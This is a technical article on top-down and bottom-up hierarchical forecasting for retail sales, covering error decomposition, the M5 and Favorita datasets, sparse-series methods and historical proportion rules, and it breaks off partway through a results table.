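# Top-Down Disaggregation of Hierarchical Forecasts: Historical and Learned Proportions

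## Forecasts that must add up

Hierarchical forecasting means predicting a set of quantities in which some are sums of others. A retail chain's sales equal the sum of its stores' sales, and each store's sales equal the sum over its products. The same holds for visitors to a country and its regions, or for electricity use in a city and its households. People who plan with these forecasts usually want them to add up as well. Top-down forecasting, one of the oldest ways to ensure this, starts with a forecast of the grand total and then divides it among the parts, which is the harder step.

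The data form a hierarchy, which is a tree of series. Each series is one quantity recorded daily or weekly. The root is the grand total. A series that splits further is called a parent and equals the sum of its children. Series with no children are called leaves.

A small bakery sells bread, cakes and jam. Its sales form four series, with the total at the root and the three products as both the root's children and the leaves. On one Saturday it sells 60 loaves, 30 cakes and 10 jars of jam, 100 items in all. The owner uses the total to decide how many people to put behind the counter. The baker needs separate figures for loaves and cakes, and whoever orders jam from the supplier needs only the jam figure.

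Large retailers also need forecasts for different purposes, but at more levels. They use forecasts for each item in each store to order stock, store-level forecasts to plan capacity and product range, and regional or national forecasts to set strategy (Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani, 2026, *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down*). The time spans also differ, since stores order daily, promotions run in blocks of six to twelve weeks, and supplier terms cover a year (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026, *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*).

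Suppose the bakery forecasts each of its four series for next Saturday, using only that series' own history. These are called base forecasts. They might be 100 for the total, 62 for bread, 33 for cakes and 11 for jam, in which case the products add up to 106. The textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies* shows how such a gap can arise without any arithmetic error. It uses three simulated products. Sales of the first rise steadily, sales of the second follow a yearly season, and sales of the third fluctuate around an average. The trend and the season are both faint in the total, so automatic model selection gave the total a flat forecast. The product forecasts picked up both patterns, so their sum could not be flat.

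The gap costs the bakery money because it has dough and jam for 106 sales but counter staff for 100. Iyer and Dabbeeru write that in a chain, this mismatch costs retailers money through stock, markdowns or lost sales.

### Coherence and three ways to get it

Forecasts are coherent when every parent equals the sum of its children. For the bakery, write $Y$ for the total and $b_1, b_2, b_3$ for bread, cakes and jam. The whole hierarchy then fits in one equation:

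$$\begin{bmatrix} Y \\ b_1 \\ b_2 \\ b_3 \end{bmatrix} = S \begin{bmatrix} b_1 \\ b_2 \\ b_3 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The top row of the summing matrix $S$ adds up the three products, and each row below copies one product. Past sales satisfy the equation automatically. A set of forecasts satisfies it only if multiplying the leaf forecasts by $S$ gives back the whole set. The set (100, 62, 33, 11) fails because its leaf forecasts add up to 106, not 100.

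Some forecasts are whole distributions, often given as many simulated outcomes. Coherence then means that each simulated outcome must add up. If one simulated Saturday has 70 loaves, 25 cakes and 5 jars, its total must be 100. It is not enough for the averages to add up, because an owner estimating the chance of a very busy day needs the simulated days with high totals to be the same days that have high product sales.

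*Single level approaches*, from Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's online OTexts textbook, describes three methods that produce coherent forecasts by forecasting only one level of the hierarchy and deriving the rest.

Bottom-up forecasting predicts every leaf and multiplies the predictions by $S$. It loses no information through aggregation and suits effects specific to one product, such as a price cut on cakes, but it relies on the noisiest data in the hierarchy.

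Top-down forecasting predicts only the root total, $F$, and multiplies it by a proportion for each leaf to get the leaf forecasts $p_1F$, $p_2F$ and $p_3F$. If the proportions sum to one, these forecasts add up to $F$ and are therefore coherent. The method requires forecasting only one series, which is usually the smoothest in the hierarchy. But the total hides changes in individual products, and any error in $F$ carries over to every leaf forecast.

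Middle-out forecasting starts at a level between the top and bottom of the hierarchy. A chain of ten bakeries could forecast each shop's total sales, add the ten forecasts to get the chain's total, and split each shop's forecast into bread, cakes and jam.

In the textbook chapter's example with three simulated products, top-down forecasts were more accurate than bottom-up forecasts for the total but less accurate for every product. Over a year of held-back data, top-down with proportions from past sales had an average absolute error of 206 units a month for the total, against 340 for bottom-up, because the forecast for the rising product was too high and raised the bottom-up total. The errors for the three products were 178, 65 and 122 units with bottom-up and 203, 150 and 168 with top-down. The author chose products with visibly different patterns, which is the case least favourable to a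 fixed split.

### Where a top-down error comes from

A short piece of algebra explains the reversal. Let a child's actual proportion be $a$, meaning its value divided by its parent's value in the same period. The child's actual value is then $aY$. A top-down forecaster who assumes the proportion $p$ and forecasts the total as $F$ predicts $pF$. The error is $aY - pF$. Subtract $pY$ and add it back, and the expression splits in two:

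$$aY - pF = (a - p)\,Y + p\,(Y - F)$$

The term $(a-p)Y$ is the proportion error, which would remain even if the total were forecast perfectly. The term $p(Y-F)$ is the error in the total multiplied by the child's assumed proportion.

For the Saturday with sales of 60 loaves, 30 cakes and 10 jars, one forecaster might predict nearly the right total, 98, but split it 70/20/10. Another might get the split almost exactly right, at 61/29/10, but predict a total of only 80.

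| Forecaster | Product | Actual | Forecast | Proportion error | Scaled error of the total | Whole error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good total, bad split | Bread | 60 | 68.6 | −10.0 | 1.4 | −8.6 |
| | Cakes | 30 | 19.6 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| | Jam | 10 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bad total, good split | Bread | 60 | 48.8 | −1.0 | 12.2 | 11.2 |
| | Cakes | 30 | 23.2 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| | Jam | 10 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

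One forecaster's absolute product errors add up to 19.2 items and the other's to 20.0, but the first missed the total by 2 items and the second by 20. Someone who checked only the total would have picked the first forecaster's 70/20/10 split, and the bakery would have run out of cakes.

The proportion errors in each half of the table sum to zero because the true and assumed proportions both sum to one. Any share the forecaster wrongly takes from cakes goes to something else. A bad split therefore never harms the forecast of the total, and accurate forecasts of the total don't show whether the split is right.

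If the proportions are exactly right, each child's forecast has a smaller error than the total in items but the same error in percentage terms. When the forecast total is 20% too low, the forecasts for bread, cakes and jam are each 20% too low, and improving the proportions cannot correct that.

The two errors can also cancel out. A forecaster who expects 120 sales and gives cakes a proportion of 0.25 predicts 30 cakes, which is exactly right even though both inputs are wrong. One good forecast of one child is therefore little evidence about the method, and judging it requires averages over many periods and children.

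In a deeper tree, the identity applies again at each parent, so an error in a parent's total carries down to everything beneath that parent. For a product within one of the ten bakeries, $Y - F$ is the error in that shop's total. If the shop's total came from splitting the chain's total, that error includes a proportion error too.

In *Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting*, Das, Kong and colleagues (2022) use the same add-and-subtract step in a proof that compares top-down with bottom-up forecasting. They apply it to the estimated coefficients of a simple regression model rather than to the forecasts of a single day. In their set-up, the errors in the proportion and in the total are unrelated on average, so the squared error splits into one part for each. This need not hold for real sales, because a promotion on cakes can raise the total and change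 the proportions on the same day.

### Two retail datasets

Research on these methods relies heavily on two datasets, which Zambon and colleagues believe are the largest public collections of retail time series. One of them, M5, comes from a 2020 forecasting competition of the same name that used Walmart data. *The M5 Accuracy competition*, by the organisers Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), describes daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores across California, Texas and Wisconsin, from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016. The last 28 days were the test period. The data also include weekly prices, holidays and other events, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with federal food assistance (SNAP).

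M5 has 30,490 leaf series, each for one product in one store. The organisers also sum these by state, store, product category and department, and by combinations of these, which gives twelve levels and 42,840 series. The nine upper levels contain only 154 series. The other 42,686 each follow a single product in one store, one state or all ten stores, and many are sparse, with long runs of zeros.

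In M5, the sales of one product in one store count towards both the store's total and the product's national total, so the series do not form a single tree. A summing matrix can still represent them. It has 42,840 rows and 30,490 columns, and each row marks the leaves that add up to one series. Competitors submitted forecasts for the leaves only, and the organisers summed them to get the other levels, so every entry was coherent, however the team had produced it.

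The other dataset comes from Corporación Favorita, a grocery chain in Ecuador. According to *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing* (2026), the raw file covers 4,036 items in 54 stores from 1 January 2013 to 15 August 2017. Items belong to classes and families, and stores to cities and states. Favorita recorded promotions but no prices. Returned goods appear as negative sales and goods sold by weight as fractional sales, so researchers have to decide how to handle both.

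### Three scores, and why they do not travel between papers

WAPE divides the total absolute error by the total actual value. A perfect forecast scores 0 and forecasting zero everywhere scores 1. The two bakery forecasters score 0.192 and 0.200 on their products, and 0.02 and 0.20 on the total. On sparse series, WAPE has a known weakness: it can favor a forecast of zero over the correct average. If jam sells two jars on one day of the week and none on the others, forecasting zero every day scores 1, while forecasting the correct weekly average of 2/7 of a jar per day scores 1.71. For this reason, Makridakis and colleagues used squared errors rather than absolute errors to score the M5 Accuracy competition.

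The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how closely a predicted distribution is concentrated around the actual value. It equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. Das and colleagues divide it by the total actual value at each level, which puts it on the same scale as WAPE.

The weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL) scores nine quantiles of the predicted distribution: the median and the ends of four prediction intervals (50%, 67%, 95% and 99%), according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page. Sales should stay below a 0.975 quantile forecast 97.5% of the time, so at that quantile the pinball loss penalizes sales above the forecast more heavily than sales below it. If the forecast is 10 and the shop sells 14, the loss is 0.975 × 4 = 3.9. If it sells 6, the loss is 0.025 × 4 = 0.1. WSPL averages these losses over the nine quantiles and the 28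 days, then divides by the average error of the naive forecast that tomorrow will equal today. In M5, each series is weighted by its dollar sales.

Lower is better for all three scores, but scores from different papers can hardly be compared because researchers select and aggregate the data differently. Das and colleagues first sum each item's sales over all stores, which leaves 3,060 series in M5 and 4,471 in Favorita and makes the leaves far smoother than sales in a single store. Zambon and colleagues keep 161,480 store-item leaves in Favorita, use only January to August 2017, and weight all series equally within a level because they have no prices. Iyer and Dabbeeru use the ten Favorita stores with the highest sales in 2016 and the items that all ten sold that year. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) uses only the upper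 154 series of M5. *On the benefits of maximum likelihood estimation for Regression and Forecasting* (2021), by Awasthi, Das and colleagues, defines a parent as the mean of its children, not their sum.

The choice of hierarchy has a large effect on scores. At the top level of Favorita, the best model in Das and colleagues has a CRPS of 0.043. The best top-level score in *Probabilistic Hierarchical Forecasting with Deep Poisson Mixtures* (Olivares, Meetei and colleagues, 2021) is 0.269 on a similarly scaled CRPS, about six times as high. But that paper uses a separate hierarchy of places for each item, so its top level is the national sales of one item, while the top level in Das and colleagues is the sales of the entire chain. Two methods can be meaningfully compared only when one study has run both on the same cut of the data.

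## Why sparse series are hard to forecast directly

Most leaf series in a retail hierarchy record so few sales that much of each day's figure is random. Forecasters have long cited this as a reason to predict totals and split them. The arithmetic is sound, but newer methods have weakened the case for this approach.

### One slow item and four hundred

If an item sells 0.25 units a day on average and customers buy it independently of one another, its daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unrelated events. The chance of selling none on a given day is $e^{-0.25}$, or about 78%. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$, twice the mean. Even a forecast equal to the true average would therefore have a root-mean-square error of 0.5 units.

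The total of 400 such items has a mean of 100. If the items are independent, their variances also add up to 100, so the total has a standard deviation of 10. That is 10% of the mean, compared with 200% for a single item.

Items in one shop are not fully independent, because rain or a payday affects many of them at once. If each item has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the sum of $N$ items has variance

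$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = N\sigma^2\,[1 + (N-1)\rho].$$

With a correlation of only 0.01, the 400 items have a total variance of 499 instead of 100, and the relative deviation rises from 10% to 22%, even though five years of daily data could not reveal so weak a correlation between any two items. The correlation also limits how much adding more items can help. Summing 40,000 independent items would bring the relative deviation down to 1%, but with a correlation of 0.01 it stays at 20%.

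Some of this shared movement is predictable, such as busier Saturdays, and it is much easier to detect in the total than in a single item. Suppose every item sells 30% more on Saturdays. The total rises from about 100 to 130, which stands out from the noise in a single week. One item's average rises from 0.25 to 0.325, and it takes about 260 Saturdays, or five years, to separate that difference from zero by two standard errors. The M5 record covers 5.4 years, and many of its products went on sale partway through.

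Trends and promotions raise the same problem. If demand for the item falls by a fifth in a year, its yearly sales drop from about 91 to 73, a drop only 1.4 times its standard deviation. The same decline across all 400 items is unmistakable. If a promotion doubles the item's expected sales for a week from 1.75 to 3.5 units, the item will still sell one unit or none in 14% of promoted weeks, and it will sell four or more in 10% of ordinary weeks. Sales during one promotion are therefore of little help in forecasting the next.

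### When zero is the best forecast

As the previous section showed, WAPE can favour a forecast of zero, because the median minimises absolute error and is zero for any item that sells on fewer than half of days. Such items are common. In the M5 test periods that Iyer and Dabbeeru used, 56% of the daily sales figures for individual items in individual stores were zero.

A shop that ordered by a forecast of zero would never stock an item that sells 0.25 units a day, although customers want at least one in 83% of weeks. Stocking four units would cover demand in 97% of weeks. Zero forecasts for 400 such items also add up to zero, while the shop sells 100 units a day. Iyer and Dabbeeru had this problem with TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google pretrained on a large collection of series. They used its mean forecasts instead of its median forecasts, which fell far below the M5 totals.

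Squared error avoids this, because the mean minimises it. For each series, the M5 Accuracy competition used

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean squared forecast error over the 28 test days}}{\text{mean squared change from one day to the next in the past}}}.$$

The organisers weighted the series within each level by dollar sales, then averaged the twelve levels equally. They called this score WRMSSE, and lower is better.

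For the Poisson item, the numerator can't fall below 0.25 and the denominator is 0.5, so forecasting the average exactly scores 0.707. Forecasting zero scores 0.79, not much worse. Forecasting 20% too high, at 0.30, scores 0.711, almost the same as a perfect forecast. But if all 400 forecasts are 20% too high, the total forecast is 120 instead of 100, and its expected squared error is five times the minimum.

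### Methods made for sparse series

Simple exponential smoothing moves a forecast part of the way towards each new observation. With a smoothing weight of 0.1, a forecast of 0.25 jars of jam a day jumps to 0.525 after a day on which three jars sell. It then shrinks by a tenth on each day without a sale. The forecast is therefore highest just after a sale, whether or not another is likely soon.

In 1972, J. D. Croston proposed smoothing two things separately: the size of a sale when one happens, $z$, and the number of days between sales, $p$. The forecast is

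$$\hat{y} = \frac{\hat{z}}{\hat{p}},$$

and it changes only when a sale occurs. Suppose the estimated size is 1.5 jars and the estimated interval is 6 days, which gives 0.25 jars a day. Three jars then sell after a gap of four days. With the same weight of 0.1, the size estimate rises to 1.65, the interval falls to 5.8, and the forecast moves to 0.28. It stays there until the next sale.

Aris Syntetos and John Boylan showed in 2005 that this forecast is too high on average because it divides by an uncertain estimate of the interval. For example, if the true interval is 6 days and the estimate is 4 half the time and 8 the other half, the average of 1/4 and 1/8 is 0.1875, while 1/6 is 0.167. Their correction multiplies the forecast by $1 - a/2$, where $a$ is the smoothing weight for the intervals, so a weight of 0.1 lowers the forecast by 5%.

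Syntetos, Boylan and Croston sorted series by the average gap between sales and by how much the sale sizes vary, to help forecasters tell when Croston's original method is good enough. Series with long gaps are "intermittent" if the sizes are steady and "lumpy" if they vary a lot. Series with short gaps are "smooth" if the sizes are steady and "erratic" if they vary a lot.

Another weakness of Croston's method is that it updates the forecast only when a sale occurs, so the forecast for a product that stops selling never falls. Teunter, Syntetos and Babai therefore replaced the interval between sales with the probability of a sale, which they update every day. Another method, ADIDA, sums daily sales into longer blocks that contain fewer zeros, forecasts the blocks and divides the result back into days.

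Makridakis and colleagues ran these methods on M5 as benchmarks. For single items in single stores, Croston's method scored 0.926, the corrected version 0.919, the probability version 0.928 and ADIDA 0.922. Simple exponential smoothing, which has no special treatment of zeros, scored 0.932. On the total, the specialised methods scored between 0.90 and 0.91, while repeating last week's sales scored 0.560. The specialised methods produce flat forecasts, so adding up 30,490 of them gives a flat total that misses the weekly cycle.

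### Why an item's own past is a strong competitor

To decide how much stock to hold, a shop needs the range of possible sales. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, compared six ways of estimating that range from each series' past. The simplest takes the quantiles directly from the item's sales history, and another does so separately for each day of the week. The other four fit a distribution for count data, such as the Poisson or versions that allow for extra variation and extra zeros.

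For single items in single stores, forecasts from the plain history had a WSPL of 0.312, and the weekday version had 0.310. The Poisson distribution scored 0.360, and only the most flexible formula, a negative binomial distribution with extra zeros, matched the plain history.

This result fits the arithmetic above, since a year of daily data is enough to estimate a 78% chance of no sale to within about two percentage points. Using the history directly also requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, whereas a Poisson distribution requires the variance to equal the mean, which is often wrong. The weekday version gained almost nothing because weekday effects in single items are small compared with the noise. However, Kolassa found that a standard time-series benchmark from the competition appeared to do better than all six, and suggested that following recent changes matters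 more than modelling counts correctly.

Iyer and Dabbeeru found something similar for the chance of selling nothing. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for no sale, 0 for a sale), so lower is better. On M5, the frequency of zero days over the past year scored 0.195, and their best model scored 0.326. The past frequency scored best on eight of their nine data sets. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because Iyer and Dabbeeru built the models' probabilities from single-number forecasts and past errors, and did not use the direct estimate of a zero that one of the models produces.

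### Learning from thousands of sparse series at once

The forecasts so far have used only each series' own data. A pooled model, which the literature calls "global", instead fits one set of parameters to many series. If 400 items share the same Saturday effect, one Saturday provides 400 observations of it, more than a single item provides in five years (260). Pooling averages out noise much as summing the series does, but the forecaster keeps each item's own price, recent sales and promotions.

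The argument depends on the items having something in common. If ice cream sales peak on hot days and soup sales on cold ones, a single shared effect describes neither product, and the model needs information such as the product category to tell them apart. Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026), in *The Nixtlaverse*, cite theoretical work by Montero-Manso and Hyndman on when one function fitted to many series can match or beat separate models.

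Retailers usually forecast with gradient-boosted trees, often using a program called LightGBM. LightGBM builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each row of training data describes one item in one store on one day by its recent sales, its price, the weekday and any holiday.

### The M5 Accuracy competition

The M5 organisers tested both approaches on the same data, using benchmarks that included exponential smoothing and ARIMA, another standard family of models for single series. For bottom-up, they fitted a model to each of the 30,490 leaves and added up the forecasts. For top-down, they fitted one model to the total and split its forecast by each leaf's proportion over the last 28 days of training data. The table gives the WRMSSE of these benchmarks and of the two leading teams.

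| Method | Total | Department in one store | Item in one store | All 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croston, bottom-up | 0.900 | 0.983 | 0.926 | 0.957 |
| ARIMA, bottom-up | 0.829 | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| ARIMA, top-down | 0.615 | 0.856 | 0.910 | 0.796 |
| Exponential smoothing, bottom-up | 0.426 | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| Exponential smoothing, top-down | 0.470 | 0.801 | 0.915 | 0.720 |
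| Exponential smoothing with events, top-down | 0.350 | 0.779 | 0.917 | 0.679 |
| Runner-up | 0.186 | 0.594 | 0.907 | 0.528 |
| Winner | 0.199 | 0.573 | 0.884 | 0.520 |

In the benchmarks, whether top-down or bottom-up was more accurate depended on the forecasting model. With ARIMA, top-down was better at every level shown. With exponential smoothing, bottom-up was better overall, and even on the total, the one series that top-down forecasts directly. But the two tied at 0.915 for single items, where one forecast and a 28-day split did as well as 30,490 separately chosen models.

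The version "with events" also uses the number of states that allow SNAP purchases that day and whether there is a special event to forecast the total. This lowered the error on the total by a quarter but did not change the error for single items, which depends far more on noise and on how the total is split than on the forecast of the total.

The winner, YeonJun Im, was an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience. Im trained 220 LightGBM models on pooled item-level data, some on a whole store and others on one category or department within a store. Im averaged the forecasts of six models for each item, then summed the averages up the hierarchy. This scored 22.4% better than the best benchmark, bottom-up exponential smoothing. According to Makridakis and colleagues, essentially all of the top 50 teams used pooled models.

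Pooling alone was not enough to beat exponential smoothing on single items. The organisers also ran a pooled neural network that received only the last 14 days of sales and two measures of how sparse the series was. It scored 0.920 on single items, better than the 0.943 of separate networks for each series. The successful teams also gave their models prices, events and longer sales histories.

The gains were largest where the data were least sparse. On average, the top 50 teams beat bottom-up exponential smoothing by 40% on the total, but by only 3% on the three levels for individual products. Kolassa points out that only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark. The winner beat the benchmark on 58.5% of series, and the benchmark beat all of the top five teams on 19.3% of series.

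Kolassa also doubts that a small gain in item-level accuracy helps a shop much, because stores often have to order in packs. Of 929 products at one European retailer, only 168 came in single units and 381 came in cartons of twelve. If a pack holds eight and the shelf is empty, forecasts of four and six units lead to the same order. However, Walmart runs few promotions, which makes simple methods look better in M5 than they might at a chain that relies on promotions.

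### How the runner-up used forecasts of the totals

The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, trained one set of pooled tree models per store using only prices and calendar information, not past sales. Anderer separately forecast the 24 series in the five highest levels with N-BEATS, a neural network that received only those series' own histories. Makridakis and colleagues write that Anderer used five multipliers to adjust the item forecasts to the trend in these upper-level forecasts, then averaged the results.

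Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, describe the adjustment as a matter of judgement. The team compared the daily totals from the two sources on charts and chose multipliers to narrow the gap between them. So forecasts of the totals guided the item forecasts, but Anderer did not split a total by proportions or use a formula for reconciliation (adjusting a set of forecasts so that they add up).

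There is little evidence that using N-BEATS forecasts to guide the adjustment helped. Anderer's final forecasts scored 0.186 on the total, slightly better than the winner's. But Ma and Fildes scored the N-BEATS forecasts at 0.344 on the total for the same 28 days, while the summed forecasts of their own pooled item-level model scored 0.188. Anderer's adjusted forecasts were therefore much better than the N-BEATS forecasts, so N-BEATS alone cannot explain the result. For single items in single stores, Anderer ranked 48th among the top 50 teams.

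### Why good item forecasts can give bad totals

Ma and Fildes suspected that the M5 ranking depended heavily on its single test period. They tested several methods on five successive 28-day periods, the last of which was the competition's. Two of the methods were pooled LightGBM models at item level. One predicted a day at a time, using each forecast as an input for the next day, and the other predicted all 28 days directly.

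They compared these with a middle-out method, which forecast the 70 store-department series with a pooled LightGBM model and split each forecast among products by each product's proportion over the previous four weeks. They also fitted a separate regression to each item and reran the winner's code. The table shows the average WRMSSE over the five periods.

| Method | Total | Item in one store | All 12 levels |
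|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regression per item, summed | 0.499 | 0.928 | 0.696 |
| Pooled item model, day by day, summed | 0.459 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| Pooled item model, 28 days at once, summed | 0.420 | 0.851 | 0.608 |
| Winner's average of six pooled models, summed | 0.380 | 0.841 | 0.584 |
| Pooled department model, split by recent proportions | 0.315 | 0.855 | 0.563 |
| Department and item models, reconciled | 0.315 | 0.835 | 0.556 |

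At item level, the day-by-day pooled model had the lowest average error, and it beat both the separate regressions and the department model's split in all five periods. More pooling also helped. For the same kind of model, the average item-level error was 0.833 when trained on all series together, 0.837 when trained per store, 0.841 per category within a store, and 0.844 per department within a store. The differences are small but consistent with the argument for pooling.

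The item models' scores on the total were erratic. The model that forecast 28 days at once scored 0.188 in the competition's test period and 0.565 in the period just before it. The day-by-day model scored 0.537 and 0.213 in those periods, respectively. The department model stayed between 0.220 and 0.410 throughout. It beat the winner's method on the overall score in four of the five periods, but not in the one that decided the competition.

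The authors explain this with the formula for the variance of a sum. If $e_i$ is the error of item $i$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(e_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j).$$

Training an item-level model reduces only the variance terms and leaves out the covariances, of which there are about 465 million among 30,490 series. Errors in the same direction add up in the total, as in the earlier example of 400 forecasts that are all 20% too high. A pooled model may be especially prone to this because it uses one set of parameters for every item, so a wrong estimate for a holiday moves all the forecasts in the same direction. Ma and Fildes found that the department model had the lowest average correlation between errors over the five periods.

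The method in the last row of the table reconciles the department model's forecasts for the nine upper levels with the day-by-day item model's forecasts for the three lower ones. It kept the department model's accuracy on the total and nearly all of the item model's accuracy on products.

### Slow items and items outside the training data

Iyer and Dabbeeru tested the bottom-up approach more widely, on nine data sets from four retailers. They forecast each item in each store and added the forecasts up to every level. They tuned two models, LightGBM and a neural network they call a world model, and also tested the plain average of their forecasts. The world model summarises an item's recent history and carries this summary forward under the planned prices and promotions.

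They counted an item as slow if it fell outside the best sellers that together make up 80% of unit sales. On M5, slow items are 63% of all items but only 20% of sales. The average of the two models scored 0.702 on slow items and 0.662 on the best sellers, with both scores covering all levels of the hierarchy. On slow items, the average had a lower error than either model alone in eight of the nine data sets. Pooled models therefore do not break down on slow items. But they did not test a top-down split on these items, so the results do not show which approach forecasts them better.

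To test directly whether a pooled model had learned a common pattern, they also kept a fifth of the items out of training on five of the data sets. Each model then forecast these items from their recent sales. On M5, the world model's error on the excluded items was 0.862, against 0.822 when it had trained on them. LightGBM did worse, at 0.918 against 0.835, and its forecasts came to only 84% of actual sales.

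Most of LightGBM's loss came from the item label, an input whose values for the excluded items did not appear in training. Removing the label lowered its error on the excluded M5 items to 0.851 and raised its forecasts to 97% of actual sales. Its error on items in the training data rose slightly, from 0.835 to 0.841. On the other four data sets, the world model was still clearly better than LightGBM without the label.

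Most of what these models learned therefore applies to items they had never trained on, though the tests covered only existing items with recent sales, not new products. Adding data from another retailer, Favorita, to the M5 training data raised overall error on M5 from 0.697 to 0.851 for LightGBM and from 0.709 to 0.733 for the world model. The useful common pattern seems to lie within one chain.

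For its benchmarks, the study fitted exponential smoothing to every series, with a seasonal pattern for the aggregates but none for single items. It then made the forecasts coherent in several ways, including bottom-up, top-down by historical proportions, and formulas that weigh all levels together. Summing the averaged forecasts of the two pooled models beat the best of these benchmarks on seven of nine data sets, with 0.658 against 0.945 on M5 and 0.403 against 0.570 on Favorita (lower is better).

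This is weak evidence against top-down forecasting for two reasons. The authors published only the best variant's score for each data set, so top-down has no separate score. Exponential smoothing also received no information about prices or promotions, while the pooled models did. Reconciled exponential smoothing still won on soft drinks and snack crackers because its forecasts were better at the upper levels.

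### How much of the claim survives

The case against forecasting sparse series directly is strongest when each series has its own model, because a single sparse series rarely has enough data to estimate seasonality or a trend. In M5, 30,490 separate exponential smoothing models did no better on single items than one forecast of the total split in fixed proportions. In Ma and Fildes's tests, separate regressions ranked last at item level.

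Most of this objection does not apply to pooled models. In every period that Ma and Fildes tested, the day-by-day pooled model beat the separate regressions and the department split at forecasting single items. Pooled models also transferred well to unseen items. But their advantage over a good split is small. The best pooled item model scored 0.833 and the department forecast with four-week proportions scored 0.855, a difference of 2.5%.

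That is surprisingly close given how rough those proportions are. An item that averages 0.25 sales a day sells about seven units in four weeks, give or take 2.6, so its measured proportion can easily be off by a third. But errors of that size barely change the item-level score. For the Poisson item, using a four-week average instead of the true average raises the score by less than 2%.

Item-level forecasts can share an error that is too small to notice in any single series but large when the forecasts are added up, so it helps to model the upper levels directly as well. These tests used a crude split, with fixed proportions from the recent past and no allowance for prices, promotions or season. M5 and its follow-up tests do not show whether better proportions would close the remaining gap at item level.

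## Splitting by historical proportions

The simplest way to split a forecast total is to assume that each child's proportion of it will be the same as in the past. Past proportions vary over time, so the forecaster needs a rule for combining them into one number per child. OTexts gives the two standard rules. Let $y_t$ be a child's sales in period $t$, $Y_t$ the total's sales, and $T$ the number of periods of history.

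The averaged proportion is the mean of the child's proportions in each period:

$$p_{\text{averaged}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{y_t}{Y_t}$$

The overall proportion is the child's average sales divided by the average total. The two $T$s cancel, so it equals the child's sales over the whole history divided by the total's sales over the whole history:

$$p_{\text{overall}} = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} y_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} Y_t} = \frac{\sum_{t} y_t}{\sum_{t} Y_t}$$

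Suppose a child series has sales of 10, 10, 10 and 40 units over four weeks, while total sales are 100, 50, 100 and 400. Its weekly proportions are 10%, 20%, 10% and 10%, which average 12.5%. Its overall proportion is 70/650, or 10.8%. If the forecast total for next week is 200 units, the child's forecast is 25 units using the average proportion and 21.5 using the overall proportion.

Under either rule, the children's proportions sum to one, so the forecasts are coherent. Both rules are in current use. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) applies the overall proportion to retail sales, and *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning* (2020) uses the averaged proportion for its top-down forecasts.

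### What each rule weights

The two answers differ because of the second week, when the child made up 20% of an unusually low total. The averaged proportion gives every week a weight of one quarter. The overall proportion is also an average of the weekly proportions, but it weights each week by its total:

$$p_{\text{overall}} = \sum_{t} w_t\,\frac{y_t}{Y_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{Y_t}{\sum_s Y_s}$$

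The quiet second week therefore gets a weight of 8%, and the busy fourth week gets 62%.

The better weighting depends on why the weekly proportions vary. If every customer independently picks this product with the same probability, a week with 400 sales carries eight times as much information as a week with 50, so the overall proportion is more precise. With these four totals, the averaged proportion would have 1.7 times the variance of the overall proportion.

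But busy weeks can also be unusual. If the fourth week was Christmas and the child sold 120 units instead of 40, the overall proportion would be 23% and the averaged proportion 17.5%. The child made up 12% of all sales in the three ordinary weeks, so both figures are too high for January, and the overall proportion is further off.

A third rule gives weeks with large totals even more weight. It uses the proportion that would have minimised the squared errors of the split in the past, which is $\sum_t y_t Y_t / \sum_t Y_t^2$. *Forecasting hierarchical time series in supply chains* (Mircetic, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, 2022) attributes the rule to Chen, Yang and Hsia (2008). It weights each week's proportion by the square of that week's total, so the fourth week gets 88% of the weight and the child's proportion is 10.1%.

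The averaged proportion is undefined when a total is zero, for example on a day when the shop is closed, because 0/0 has no value. The forecaster has to leave such days out. If the proportions for a closed day were counted as zero, then with four normal days and one closed day the children's averaged proportions would sum to 0.8, and a fifth of the forecast total would not be allocated to any child. The overall proportion is unaffected, since a closed day adds nothing to either of its sums.

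Very small totals cause a similar problem without any warning. Suppose the only sale in a fifth week is of this child. Its proportion for that week is 100%, which raises the averaged proportion from 12.5% to 30%. The overall proportion rises only from 10.8% to 10.9%.

When totals are large and fairly steady, the choice between the two standard rules hardly matters. Yang, Boyer and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Operator-Valued Kernels*, tested both on monthly domestic tourism in Australia from 1998 to 2016. The leaves are 304 series, each for one region and one purpose of travel, such as business or holidays. The table gives the squared error over the last 24 months, in millions. The separate forecasts do not add up, and the other methods start from them.

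| Method | Country | States | Zones | Regions | Region and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts | 2.71 | 1.69 | 1.30 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
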